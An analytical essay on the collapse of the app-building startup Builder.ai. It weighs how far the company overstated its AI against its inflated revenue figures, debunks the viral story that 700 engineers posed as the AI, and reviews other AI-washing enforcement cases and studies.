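# What Builder.ai's collapse implies for trust in AI capability claims

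## What Builder.ai claimed, what it built and why it failed

Builder.ai was a London company that sold custom smartphone and web apps to customers who did not write code. Sachin Dev Duggal founded it in 2016 as Engineer.ai. Its best-known promise was that artificial intelligence (AI) had made building an app as easy as ordering a pizza. It raised more than $450 million from investors that included Microsoft and the Qatar Investment Authority, and at its peak they valued it at about $1.5 billion. It became insolvent in May 2025.

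Since then, people arguing over whether to believe what firms say about AI have often cited Builder.ai. Most of what firms say about AI consists of capability claims, which are statements about what an AI system can do, how well, and with how much human help. In Builder.ai's case, nearly all the trouble concerns the amount of human help. AI washing means overstating the part that AI plays in a product or company. A firm whose software works can still be AI washing if it credits the software with work that people do.

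Commentary on Builder.ai often conflates three questions: whether the company overstated its AI, whether companies commonly do so, and whether AI systems are generally less capable than their makers say. Builder.ai's record is direct evidence only on the first question, and the answer depends on which claim is examined and when the company made it.

### What the company said

In 2018 the company claimed that AI and reusable blocks of code could make at least 80% of an app. Duggal went a little further on stage in New Delhi that year. TNW's *This startup's 'AI' to build your apps is just a bunch of human devs* (2019) reports that he told the audience AI did the majority of the work and more than 26,000 engineers around the world added the missing pieces. He said AI had done 82% of the work on the event's own app in under an hour, and human engineers had then spent five weeks finishing the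 rest. By his account, people did nearly all of the work if it is measured in hours rather than in parts of the app.

Builder.ai's later claims were about speed and price. In 2021 the company advertised an app in three days. A company profile on TechRound promised apps "up to 6x faster and up to 70% cheaper than traditional human teams". Figures Duggal gave in an interview with Warnock (2023), *Why this AI founder calls himself chief wizard instead of CEO*, allow a rough check on the speed. He said the average project took three to four months, against 12 to 18 months at a traditional software firm. By his own estimates for both, Builder.ai was three to six times faster. Reaching "6x" requires comparing his shortest time for Builder.ai with his longest for a traditional firm, and three days cannot have been typical.

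The company gave its AI a name and a face, Natasha. Microsoft's partner page *Builder.ai* describes Natasha as "the world's first AI Product Manager", working with an assembly line of more than 650 "Lego-like" building blocks. Natasha was a brand name for all of the company's AI products, from a customer chatbot to a code generator, so it is hard to tell which product a claim like "Natasha builds your app" refers to.

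Builder.ai did disclose its human workforce. An undated company brochure, *Putting the AI into Builder.ai*, introduces "exceptionally talented human developers" on its first page. It then goes through the work stage by stage and gives what amount to automation rates (the share of a task that software completes without a person). It says software gathered 80% of the information for scoping a project and turned a finished design into front-end code (the part of an app that users see) in 60 seconds. At the development stage, apparently 40% of the code came ready-made and the other 60% needed customization, although the layout makes it possible to read the two numbers the other way round. The brochure also describes "total automation" as a goal the company was still working toward. Customers who read it carefully would have expected people to do a good deal of the building, unlike those who had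 only heard the New Delhi speech.

### The 2019 investigation

The Wall Street Journal published the first serious challenge to the company's claims in August 2019, after speaking to current and former employees and reviewing company documents. According to TNW's summary of the findings, the company did not use AI to build apps, had started developing its AI only about two months earlier, and was at least a year from using it in its core services. Inc42's *AI-Driven Or Sham?* adds that few of the senior staff had any expertise in AI or machine learning.

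Insiders with documents are decent evidence, but they can have grievances. One of the critics, former chief business officer Robert Holdheim, had sued the company in Los Angeles that February, saying that it fired him after he confronted Duggal about the misuse of funds. According to TNW, Duggal replied that every startup "exaggerates to get funding". The suit ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on either man's account.

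Duggal answered the accusation by saying that the system calculated all prices and timelines automatically, with inputs from "shallow two-layer neural networks", as Analytics India Magazine reported. The Verge's account, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI Startup Claims To Automate App Making But Actually Just Uses Humans*, mentions language processing for price estimates and a "decision tree" for assigning tasks to developers. These are real techniques, so it goes too far to say that the company had no AI at all, but none of them writes code. The company also said in the same reply that automatic programming was at least seven years away. If so, AI could have done "the majority of the work" in 2018 only if reusing code that people had written earlier counts as AI, and most listeners would not understand the phrase that way. The case that the company's claims from that period were AI washing is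 strong, and it rests largely on what the company itself conceded.

The seven-year forecast was wrong. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could write usable code much sooner, and Builder.ai announced its own code generator in December 2023.

### How Natasha worked

In July 2025 the magazine Rest of World published an investigation, based on accounts from a dozen former employees, into whether Builder.ai was even an AI company. The most detailed technical answer for the company's last two years comes from *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* (2025), an article by the software engineer Gergely Orosz in his newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer. Orosz interviewed former engineers and concluded that the company had a working code generator. Using the article and the brochure, we can reconstruct fairly fully how an order went through the system.

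1. The customer described an app to Natasha. Machine-learning software recommended features, using the history of every feature the company had built before, and put together an instant prototype.
2. Other models estimated how long the job would take, and the customer got a price and a schedule up front.
3. A database linked each feature to the reusable blocks that implemented it, so that the build could start from existing parts.
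4. For code that still had to be written, the system broke the work into tasks, each with conditions that the finished feature had to meet, and an LLM planned the steps.
5. The system wrote tests first. Then it generated the code, using OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, ran the code against the tests, and submitted it for inclusion in the project only if every test passed.
6. Human developers customized the result in the company's own programming environment. Software compared the screens of the app with the designs that the customer had approved, and people tested it again.

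This design was real. The company's engineers kept a set of coding benchmarks (fixed tests with a scoring rule), ran them whenever a new model came out, and picked whichever model did best. Orosz thought the result felt about on a par with Devin and Factory, two AI coding tools from other companies. This was an impression rather than a measurement, and it relied on people who had built the product and feared for their careers. GPT and Claude provided the code-writing ability, and Builder.ai built the system around them.

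As evidence of who did the work, the staffing is better than the design. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that about 15 engineers built the code generator, most of them in the UK, and that the whole AI team peaked at around 30. The company had another 300 or so internal engineers, who spent much of their time building in-house equivalents of Zoom, Slack and Jira that it could simply have bought. Outsourcing firms supplied a further 500 to 1,000 developers, in India, Vietnam, Romania, Ukraine, Poland and elsewhere, to work on customers' apps. (This figure is the likely seed of the false story that 700 engineers had posed as the AI.)

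In 2024 the company was working on more than 500 client apps. Dividing the number of outside developers by the number of apps gives very roughly one or two developers per app. The ratio is crude, since a developer may have split the week between several customers, but it is close to the figure Duggal gave Warnock in 2023. He said a piece of software took between 1.2 and 1.8 people, and that he wanted to reduce that to between 0.5 and 0.8.

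Yash Mittal, a former associate product director, wrote that the external developer network was the main bottleneck to growth. Contractors billed for eight hours but worked fewer, and the company spent nearly two years getting this under control, using facial recognition to check who was at the keyboard and software to flag suspicious timesheets. This bottleneck suggests that the company's software was not doing most of the building.

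So the AI was real, and people did most of the work. Both can be true because the software's share of the work depends on how it is measured. Software can recommend the features, fetch the standard login screen and draft the first version of the code, and by a count of features or lines it may then have produced most of the app. But most of the time goes into the parts specific to the customer, such as odd business rules, connections to other systems, and changes of mind. The reusable blocks make the AI's share even harder to judge, because fetching a login screen that somebody wrote two years ago is useful automation, but it is a stretch to call it AI.

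Duggal has always denied misleading anyone. In response to the Wall Street Journal's report, he said the company had always been clear with customers and investors about its "human-assisted AI", and he told Warnock he was glad the article had come out because it helped the company focus. After the collapse, his legal representative told BusinessCloud (2025) that critics were ignoring a publicly known "human-in-the-loop platform", in which engineers worked alongside automation tools and LLMs. This seems a fair description of the product in 2024, and the brochure supports it, but it does not excuse the New Delhi speech. The verdict on the later years has to be more tentative, because "6x faster" and "70% cheaper" are claims about the whole service, people included, and could be inflated even if the company described its AI accurately.

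### Where the money went

A different series of events brought the company down. It began in late 2024, when Builder.ai drew on a $50 million debt facility from lenders led by the Israeli firm Viola Credit. Yazhou Sun of Bloomberg reported in *Startup Builder.ai overestimated sales by 300% to key creditors* (2025), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the company had told these lenders to expect revenue of $220 million for 2024.

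In December Duggal asked the board for more money. The directors ordered a new review of the accounts, which put the year's revenue closer to $100 million. By February 2025 they had forced Duggal out as chief executive, replaced him with Manpreet Ratia, an executive at Jungle Ventures, one of the investors, and authorised a $75 million injection. An independent auditor later put the revenue at about $50 million. The lenders then seized the roughly $37 million in the company's accounts, and on 20 May Builder.ai told its staff that it was going out of business.

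The Financial Times obtained slightly different numbers, which came from provisional accounts the company had submitted to its auditor. In the passage that The Pragmatic Engineer quotes, revenue for 2024 drops from $220 million to around $55 million, and sales for 2023 from $180 million to roughly $45 million. The change to the 2023 figure matters more than the difference between $50 million and $55 million. The $220 million began as a forecast, and an honest company can miss a forecast, even badly. But 2023 was over when the company reported $180 million for it, so a missed forecast can't explain why that figure fell by three quarters.

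One possible explanation is round-tripping, in which two companies bill each other similar amounts to inflate their apparent sales. *Builder.ai faked business with Indian firm VerSe to inflate sales, sources say* (Sun, Bergen and Purnell, 2025) reported, based on documents and unnamed insiders, that Builder.ai and VerSe Innovation, an Indian social-media company, did this from 2021 to 2024, often without providing any product or service. VerSe's co-founder Umang Bedi called the allegation "absolutely baseless and false", and VerSe disputes that the two companies billed each other roughly equal amounts.

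Suppose the allegation is true in full. Bloomberg's reporters put Builder.ai's income from VerSe at close to $60 million over the four years. The gap between the old and new figures for 2023 and 2024 alone is $300 million. So VerSe could account for a fifth of the gap at most, and most of it must have come from somewhere else. (BusinessCloud gives $180 million as the sum that each company billed the other. This is three times Bloomberg's figure and happens to match the original sales number for 2023, so it may be a mix-up.)

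Unpaid bills are one likely source of the rest. *Builder.ai faced US probe before company collapsed, reports say* (Nicol-Schwarz, 2025) cites a Financial Times report that payments for sales already on the books had gone uncollected for long periods, and that a law firm hired by the new management found signs of efforts to inflate revenue. Former employees had separately told Bloomberg that sales figures were sometimes more than 20% higher than actual bookings.

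Ratia offered milder explanations. In March 2025 the company confirmed that it had cut its sales estimates for the second half of 2024 by about 25%, and Ratia told Bloomberg, in *Microsoft-Backed AI Firm Hires Auditors After Overstating Sales* (2025), that some sales channels "did not come through". He also said that discounts to customers might explain discrepancies in the reported sales. After the collapse he blamed the lenders, complaining in a memo to investors, which Nicol-Schwarz describes, that they had cut off all access to the borrowed funds while the turnaround was on track. He may have been right about the timing, since a company with $37 million in the bank can usually last a little longer, but the lenders had expected $220 million in revenue and found about $50 million, so they had an obvious reason to take the remaining money.

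The AI may have played an indirect part in the failure. A business that needs a developer or two for every customer has costs like an agency's. Orosz's sources also blamed a lack of focus, with staff divided over whether the main product was Natasha or the bespoke development service. These problems may explain why real sales were so low, but they do not explain why the reported sales were four times higher.

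### What investigators have alleged

Official inquiries have also focused on the company's finances. Bloomberg's *US Prosecutors Sought Builder.ai Data After Sales Overstated* (2025) reports that federal prosecutors in the Southern District of New York asked the company for financial statements, accounting policies and a customer list, and that its general counsel told employees on 8 May 2025 to preserve documents. A request for documents is not an accusation, and none of the reported items concerns how Natasha worked. The main US holding company later filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy (liquidation) in Delaware. BusinessCloud reported that the filing listed more than 200 creditors, liabilities of up to $100 million and assets of less than $10 million.

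Duggal faces a criminal case in India over allegations that he received laundered money, not over the quality of Builder.ai's software. *UK Builder.ai Founder Charged In India Over Siphoned Funds* (Crosby, 2026) reported in April 2026 that law enforcement had filed a complaint calling him "the key beneficiary" of millions of dollars siphoned from a defunct electronics manufacturer. *Builder.ai's UK founder faces fraud claim in India* (Coyle and Rubenfeld, 2026) also describes the allegation. The complaint follows a long investigation into Videocon, an Indian group with which Duggal had an earlier business venture. Investigators had also asked about transactions between Videocon and Builder.ai. Duggal had earlier denied any wrongdoing in the Videocon affair and appealed against an arrest warrant.

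As far as press coverage up to April 2026 goes, no court or regulator has ruled on whether Builder.ai misdescribed its AI.

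## The lessons commentators drew, and the false story behind many of them

The press first covered Builder.ai's collapse as a story about the company's accounts. On 20 May 2025, Heal and Smith (2025) reported in *Inside the collapse of Microsoft-backed UK tech unicorn Builder.ai* that Qatar and other investors were realising they might have backed a business with largely artificial revenues. Eleven days later, Business Today's *'700 Indian engineers posed as AI'* (2025) said the company had collapsed "after revelations" that 700 engineers in India, rather than AI, powered its product. This second story is false, and much of the commentary on Builder.ai depends on it.

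### How the story spread

According to The Pragmatic Engineer, the Financial Times traced the claim to a post on X by a self-described crypto enthusiast with no history of reporting. This was almost certainly the post by Bernhard Engelbrecht, founder of Ebern Finance, that Business Today quoted and the political blog Crooks and Liars (2025) reprinted. Engelbrecht wrote that customers' requests went to an Indian office where "700 Indians wrote code instead of AI", and that the resulting apps were often buggy and hard to maintain. Hundreds of outsourced developers, in India and elsewhere, did work on customers' apps, but the claim that they did so "instead of AI" was false.

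Linas Beliūnas, who writes a finance newsletter, repeated the claim to more than 500,000 followers on LinkedIn. Gadget Review's *This "AI Startup" Was Just 700 Coders in Disguise* quotes him as saying that the company "had no AI" and that its developers were "pretending to write code as AI". By the time the story reached International Business Times' *AI Startup Backed by Microsoft Revealed to Be 700 Indian Employees*, the engineers were "pretending to be chatbots". The story had changed from engineers writing code for customers to engineers impersonating a machine in conversation.

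Some outlets also gave the claim authority it lacked. Xataka On's *Builder.ai Promised to Revolutionize Programming With AI* credited the discovery to "investigators", but took its account of how the scheme worked from Engelbrecht. Crooks and Liars wrote on 5 June that Builder.ai "now admits" it, although the company had made no such admission. ITPro, which saw little evidence for the claim, reported in *‘The latest example of FOMO investing’* that the company strongly disputed it.

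A few people did check the story. *Allegation*, from the German technology site heise online, treated it as an accusation and noted that the new information reportedly came from "financial industry circles". The moderator of Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers, spent half an hour looking for evidence and found only a LinkedIn post. He concluded in *Builder.ai Collapses* that "the substantiated claim is boring and the lurid claim is unsubstantiated".

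Gergely Orosz, whose interviews with former engineers supply much of what is known about the code generator, had repeated the story himself but corrected it a week later. On 12 June, he wrote in *The Pulse #137* (Orosz, 2025) that he had since spoken to people who worked there, that the detail was untrue, and that he had not yet seen another publication retract it. The next day, the technology site eWEEK published *700 Engineers* (Abdullahi, 2025), with the claim in the headline. Mousicos (2025) had made the same claim a week earlier in *AI Chatbot Turns Out to Be 700 Engineers in India*, which still carried it in 2026. In October 2025, BusinessCloud amended its original report to include Duggal's denial, but another of its articles from that autumn cites "a raft of evidence" that Natasha was really 700 Indian coders.

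The story also appears in a database that researchers might reasonably consult. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that collects news of harm involving AI. Its September 2025 entry, *Builder.ai Collapses After Falsely Claiming AI Capabilities*, describes the company as "relying on human labor instead of AI". An AI system wrote that summary from Chinese-language news articles, two of which mention the 700 coders in their headlines, so the entry adds no evidence beyond the press coverage. According to the page, its contents should not be reported as the OECD's official view. The entry also classes the case as an AI incident because the presence of AI can be "reasonably inferred from the claims and marketing", which is hard to reconcile with the summary's claim that the company used human labor instead.

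The episode also hurt people who had no part in any deception. Former engineers told Orosz they feared for their job prospects, since employers might now think the real AI product they had worked on was a hoax. Builder.io, an unrelated company that also sells AI tools for building software, had to keep explaining that it was not Builder.ai. "FOR THE LAST TIME GUYS, THIS IS A DIFFERENT COMPANY", its chief executive Steve Sewell wrote on LinkedIn, and some people told him to change the name anyway. Dexerto's article on the mix-up, *Builder.io in PR nightmare after AI rival exposed*, repeated the 700-engineer story as fact.

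### Why the hoax would have made little sense in 2024

Orosz also asked how anyone would run such a scheme. Suppose a customer types a request and one of 700 hidden developers writes the code by hand. The answer takes 10 to 30 minutes, too long for any customer to mistake the developer for software. Streaming the developer's typing makes the wait feel shorter, but simple tasks still take suspiciously long. So the organiser offers a bonus for finishing within three minutes and lets the developers use any tool. In 2024 they would use a large language model, because the models could already write good code in that time. The developers would then only be passing text between the customer and the model, and the organiser could save their wages by connecting the two directly. Builder.ai's code generator connected customers to a model in roughly this way.

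The argument from response times works well against the chatbot version of the story, but it depends on the customer expecting an answer within minutes. Someone who waits three months for a finished app learns nothing from response times, so the argument doesn't address the milder charge that people did most of the building while the company credited its AI. One Hacker News commenter suggested that a developer with a good library of components might still beat a language model at producing a website that works correctly. That would be a reason to employ developers, but it wouldn't justify hiding their role.

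The thought experiment also doesn't cover 2019, when cheap models that could write an app's code did not exist and, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, people were writing it. It is also weak because companies sometimes do things that make no sense, as Builder.ai did when it built its own version of Zoom. The engineers' testimony is therefore better evidence against the hoax claim than the thought experiment, even though the engineers had reputations to protect.

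### What commentators concluded

Carrie Osman, who runs the private equity adviser Cruxy, told ITPro that Builder.ai was the "latest example of FOMO investing", meaning investing out of fear of missing out. She said investors under pressure to find uses for AI rush into deals, inflate valuations and sideline due diligence (the checks made before paying). To support the point about pressure, ITPro cites Silicon Valley Bank figures showing that funds listing AI as a focus raised about 40% of all the money venture funds took in during 2024, up from 10% in 2021. The figures don't measure how carefully investors checked companies before putting money in.

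Lawyers drew a more practical lesson. In *Artificial Intelligence and Fraud*, an article in the Federal Bar Association's magazine, Breault (2025) advised creditors' lawyers to stop taking technological claims at face value. She also advised AI companies to keep verifiable evidence that their AI works and is in use, and to tell investors clearly which steps software performs and which people do. Breault cites the Wall Street Journal's 2019 investigation for the statement that Builder.ai's AI was "reportedly human engineers". The investigation is a far better source than a post on X, but it was six years old and describes the company before it had a code generator. Her advice still holds, because investors need to know how much of the work people do even when the software is good.

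In ESG News' *AI Washing Becomes the New Greenwashing*, Matt Bird compares AI washing to greenwashing, the practice of overstating a company's environmental record to attract money. He describes three forms of AI washing: exaggerating how far a system runs without people, labelling ordinary software as AI, and forecasting growth that depends on automation the company has not achieved. Builder.ai's record contains a plausible example of each: the New Delhi speech, the reusable blocks of code, and the "total automation" that its brochure gave as a goal. Bird also explains that a valuation that assumes software-like margins is wrong for a company with an agency's costs. His argument depends on hundreds of engineers having done much of the work, which is true, and not on their having posed as AI.

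ITPro wrote that "the real damage lay in the numbers, not the tech". Manpreet Ratia, Duggal's successor, also explained the failure in financial terms. The company's insolvency announcement, quoted by heise online, spoke of "historical challenges and past decisions" that had hurt its financial position. Ratia had an interest in this explanation because he was trying to rescue the business and needed people to value its product. ITPro had no such interest, and the sequence of events supports the financial explanation.

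### Endorsements and due diligence

Before the collapse, outsiders could point to impressive names as evidence that Builder.ai's technology was good. Microsoft had invested in the company. Fast Company, a business magazine, had ranked it among the most innovative AI companies, third behind Google and OpenAI according to a picture caption in *The Rise and Fall of Builder.ai* (Negi, 2026). The accounting firm EY had given Duggal an Entrepreneur of the Year award. Bloomberg's *‘Entrepreneur of the Year’ Brings First Big Bust to the AI Boom* (2025) describes how the company sponsored glitzy events at Davos in January 2024, where the BBC put Duggal on air as an AI expert.

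A company can receive investment, a high ranking and awards without anyone measuring what its product does. Investors act on what they expect to gain, and Microsoft may have expected cloud revenue as well as a return on its shares, though it has not said so. Builder.ai bought cloud computing, and the Financial Times reported that it ended up owing Microsoft about $30 million and Amazon $88 million. A cloud provider may profit from a startup with ordinary technology as long as the startup pays its bills. A magazine can rank companies for innovation based on their announcements, without timing how long an app takes to build. The EY award honours an entrepreneur rather than a piece of software, and if the judges looked at sales growth, the figures available to them were the ones the company later cut by three quarters.

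The former engineers whom Orosz interviewed had fallen for the endorsements too. One had trusted the leadership because of the EY award. The engineers knew the software well enough to judge it themselves, but they could not see the accounts, and the award misled them about the company's finances.

Another case in Breault's article shows how little an investor's name can mean. The bankruptcy trustee of Augustus Intelligence, an American AI startup, sued its lead investor, who had promised $50 million in writing. The founder used that promise to attract other investors, who put in $30 million without knowing that a secret verbal deal released the lead investor from the promise.

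None of this establishes that Builder.ai's backers failed to check the technology. Bird asks what due diligence investors did on the technical claims, and press coverage does not answer the question. An anonymous Hacker News commenter claims to have vetted Builder.ai around 2019 as an intern at a venture firm, and to have become suspicious within 15 minutes after reading employee reviews and running a few searches. If true, at least one investor did look, but nobody has verified the account. The better-documented checks came in 2025, after the investors had already paid. DealStreetAsia's *Builder.ai faked revenue with India's VerSe Innovation through round-tripping* reports that Jungle Ventures brought in an independent auditor, who examined the finances.

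The dates of the funding rounds are more informative. Negi lists a $65 million round in 2021, and the startup news site Sifted reports another of $250 million in May 2023. So at least $315 million of the roughly $450 million arrived after the Wall Street Journal had questioned whether the AI existed. The investors may never have looked, or they may have read the article, concluded that the company had moved on, and bet that language models would let it keep its old promise. That was not a silly bet in 2023. Osman's diagnosis fits the first possibility, but the public evidence doesn't show which is correct.

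### Whether the company overstated its AI

Showing that Builder.ai overstated its AI requires a claim, an account of what the system did at the time, and some reason to think the claim would have misled an ordinary listener. All three exist for 2018 and 2019, but the case for 2024 is weaker. Hacker News commenters argued over how open the company had been about its developers. One quoted the company's website, where Natasha picks a developer "who then customises your code", as proof that there was nothing to expose. Another replied that the company had spent years pretending AI did the work. Each has a point, but they are referring to different statements. The 700-engineer story adds no evidence for either side.

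### Whether overstatement caused the collapse

The evidence here is much weaker. The story cannot have caused the collapse, despite what Business Today and Dexerto implied, because the press picked it up after the insolvency. The underlying doubts about the AI had been public for more than five years, and Builder.ai raised most of its money in that time. But the company lasted only a few months after its directors learned that the revenue figures were wrong. Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025) names the gap between forecast and actual sales as one factor in the lenders' decision to act.

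Overstating automation could still plausibly have led, indirectly, to overstating revenue. A company that promises more automation than it has will also promise faster delivery than it can manage. Customers whose apps arrive late or broken leave or refuse to pay, and revenue falls short, which gives managers a motive to inflate it. There is evidence for some of these steps. The National (2025), citing employees and other media, reported that Builder.ai struggled to create reliable products and missed its revenue expectations. A 2024 Financial Times report, as summarised by BusinessCloud, included former employees' complaints about late delivery. It also included cases of unhappy customers, which lawyers attributed to "unforeseen technical challenges" or customers pausing their projects.

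It is a reasonable hypothesis that Builder.ai's AI marketing led to late projects, and that these cost it customers and revenue. But nobody has published how many customers left, how many of them cited delays, or how much revenue went with them. Software projects also run late at agencies that make no claims about AI, so delays alone do not show that the marketing was to blame. A more modest claim is easier to defend, that the AI story helped a development agency raise far more money than agencies usually do and so made its eventual failure much larger.

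### Whether AI in general is oversold

Crooks and Liars responded to the news with "Dude, I TOLD you AI was vaporware!", meaning a product that is announced but never delivered. Builder.ai is one company, and it became famous because it failed, so its case is not enough to support a conclusion this broad. That would require comparing makers' claims with measured performance across many AI systems, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

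Even if the 700-engineer story were true, it would show only that one firm did not use AI, not that AI couldn't have done the job. Gadget Review believed the same story and drew nearly the opposite lesson, that Builder.ai had faked what other companies were "now actually delivering". Orosz's debunking also suggests that AI could do the work, since the hoax would have been a waste of money only because language models could already write good code. Those models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and false sales figures at one of their customers are not evidence about how well the models work.

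## How common inflated AI claims are, and what they cost

Other firms have also overstated their AI, as Builder.ai did, and US authorities have brought cases against several of them. These cases are good evidence of how particular firms inflated their claims, or allegedly did, but they can't establish how common the practice is. Investigators pursue the cases they hear about and think they can win. Calculating a rate would also require a count of the firms whose claims were accurate, which investigators have no reason to make.

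### The Nate case

Albert Saniger founded the shopping app Nate in 2018. A user who found sneakers on any retailer's website could tap "buy", and the app would supposedly choose the size, enter the billing and shipping details and confirm the order. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he raised more than $40 million, in part by telling investors that Nate could transact "without human intervention" except in certain "edge cases". The app's automation rate was "effectively zero", according to the prosecutors, and hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

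The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets, sued Saniger at the same time. In its complaint, the SEC (2025) alleges that he told one investor the automation rate was above 90% when people were placing virtually all the orders. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in *The First Real Test* (2026), mentions a second figure, a "success" rate of 93% to 97%. These are easy to confuse. An order succeeds if the sneakers get bought, whoever fills in the form, so a company could have a high success rate with no automation at all. (The SEC's case summary, *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), alleges that Nate's real success rate was also lower than he told investors.)

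Nate seems to have tried to build the product. Prosecutors say that Saniger acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but that it never completed purchases consistently. He allegedly hid this even from most of his staff, restricting access to the internal dashboard that showed the automation rate and calling the data a "trade secret". After a tropical storm hit the Philippines in October 2021, Nate opened another call centre in Romania to deal with the backlog. According to CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI*, the indictment alleges that Saniger had investors' orders moved up the queue. An investor who tried the app would have seen the order go through without learning whether software or a person had placed it.

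In June 2022 the news site The Information reported that Nate relied on human labour (Fortune, 2025). Saniger allegedly responded that the company used "humans-in-the-loop" only for a few purposes, such as labelling data and completing edge cases. Duggal's representative later used nearly the same phrase about Builder.ai. The phrase can describe a service in which people place one order in a hundred or all of them, so it means little without an automation rate. Nate collapsed in 2023, and its investors lost almost their entire investment.

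The alleged scheme closely resembles the one that commentators wrongly attributed to Builder.ai. It was more practical for Nate because shoppers don't watch the checkout and may not notice a delay of a few minutes, and because no cheap software could do the job in 2019. Nate's claim is also easier to judge, because a person either had to complete the purchase or didn't, whereas the software's share of building an app depends on how one measures it.

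Saniger denies the charges, and "effectively zero" remains an allegation until a court rules. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported his plea in December 2025, along with a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain. As of June 2026, pretrial motions were due in September and the court had set a status conference for 5 November. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers call his case the first over AI disclosures to head toward trial instead of a settlement.

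### The SEC's other cases

The SEC's first AI-washing cases were much smaller. In March 2024 it settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said its machine learning could pick out companies and trends on the verge of success, and Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found these statements false and misleading. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

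Presto Automation, which sold a voice system that takes drive-through orders, settled with the SEC in January 2025. State of AI's *AI-Washing Liability*, a secondary summary of the SEC's order, reports that Presto claimed to have eliminated the need for human order-taking, while workers in the Philippines and India had to help with more than 70% of orders. If that figure is right, the software handled less than 30% of orders alone, so the product was real but Presto described it falsely. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Evolution of AI Washing Enforcement* contrasts the Nate charges with an unnamed company's settlement four months earlier, which carried no fine. That company is probably Presto. The SEC treated its conduct as negligent, whereas prosecutors accuse Saniger of lying on purpose.

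One executive has gone to prison. Paul Roberts, who ran the advertising-technology firm Kubient, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day.

According to the SEC, the company's stock-market offering documents said that its AI had caught about 300% more advertising fraud than rival products, when it had analysed no actual data. The Justice Department described the criminal case as accounting fraud, so the prison term does not measure how severely courts treat false claims about AI alone.

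Quinn Emanuel's lawyers group inflated AI claims with older technology frauds. Theranos ran most of its blood tests on modified commercial machines while promoting its own analyser, and Nikola filmed a prototype vehicle rolling down a slope as if it were driving under its own power. As with Nate, investors could see a result but not what had produced it.

### What firms say and whom they hire

Statistical studies come closer to measuring how common the problem is, because they start from a large group of firms rather than from those that got caught. Boyuan Li, a finance researcher at the University of Florida, compared what US public companies said about their AI plans (AI talk) with the AI expertise their workforces actually had (AI walk) from 2016 to 2024. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) describes the method in four steps.

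1. For each year, a language-analysis program learned from earnings calls which 100 terms managers used most like "AI". The list changes over time, and "generative AI" terms become prominent only in 2023.
2. ChatGPT read the passages containing those terms in managers' prepared remarks. Li kept only passages about in-house AI work that required skilled employees, and discarded those about outsourced AI.
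3. The talk score counts the remaining terms, gives more weight to those closest in meaning to "AI", and divides by the length of the transcript.
4. The walk score is the number of AI-related jobs in employees' online résumés, as a percentage of all the firm's jobs with descriptions in the previous quarter.

Li excluded technology firms, firms with fewer than 100 employees in the data, and firms that never mentioned AI. That left 721 companies and 20,135 firm-quarters (one company in one quarter).

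Companies that talked more about AI tended to hire more AI staff. But large, well-funded firms do more of both, so Li also compared each firm with itself over time. On this comparison, a rise in talk did not predict a rise in AI staff over the next two years, though it had before 2019. An investor choosing between two companies could therefore still learn something from which one talks more about AI, but should not take a sudden increase in talk as a sign that hiring will follow.

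A 2026 conference poster by Li, also titled *AI Washing*, counts 246 "AI washing incidents" up to mid-2022, in which a firm talked about AI and then hired nobody for it in the following two years. Dividing 246 by 20,135 doesn't show that AI washing is rare, because most firm-quarters probably contain no AI talk. Even in mid-2024, only about 20% of firms mentioned AI on their calls. The definition also excludes firms that promised a great deal and hired one person.

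The measure is also loose because a firm can get AI without hiring, by retraining its staff or buying a finished system. Li's filter removes talk about outsourcing, but a manager may sincerely plan to build something in-house and later find a cheaper product on the market. Builder.ai needed only a small team for its code generator because it rented the models. As good models became available to rent, the link between serious AI plans and AI hiring may have weakened for innocent reasons. Li does have evidence that walk measures something real, since firms with more AI staff later filed more and better AI patents, while firms with more talk did not.

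Li's evidence on motives more strongly suggests deliberate hype. After ChatGPT's release, firms whose chief executives stood to gain most from a higher share price talked more about AI without a matching increase in AI staff. Firms also talked much more about AI on calls held within a week of selling new shares, when investors rewarded such talk about seven times as strongly as at other times.

On average, the reward for talk is small. In the poster, a one-standard-deviation increase in talk (a typical-sized difference) goes with a share price about 0.2% higher over three days, but this reverses to a loss of 1.9% within a year. The same increase in walk goes with no gain at first and a gain of 9.3% after 12 months. The reversal is less clear in the 2025 draft, where talk in general kept a modest positive association with returns for up to a year, and only firms whose talk was not followed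 by any AI staff lost value. Firms that hire AI specialists may also prosper for other reasons, so the hiring did not necessarily cause the 9.3% gain.

*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) found a similar gap between AI rhetoric and action among non-financial companies listed in mainland China between 2018 and mid-2025. Wen and Guo measured rhetoric by multiplying the frequency of AI terms in financial reports by an exaggeration score that an AI model gave the companies' investor slides. They measured action by combining patents, spending recorded as AI assets, and the pay of key technical staff. More rhetoric did not predict more action, and the gap was wider at firms that had trouble raising money.

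The Chinese measure of action is broader than Li's, so it is less open to the objection that companies can act on AI in ways other than hiring. The measure of rhetoric is harder to interpret because it already includes a judgement that the company is exaggerating. It would be surprising if a high score predicted real investment. Wen and Guo also report that share prices rise at first and fall later, but they give inconsistent dates for the fall, within 180 days in the abstract and between six and twelve months in the introduction.

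Neither study gives the share of AI claims that are false. Both measure how much firms talk, without checking their statements against their systems. The closest figure is one Wen and Guo cite from other researchers, who found that about 30% of Chinese listed firms engaged in some degree of "catering disclosure", or telling investors what they want to hear. That figure covers announcements about digital transformation, a much wider subject than AI.

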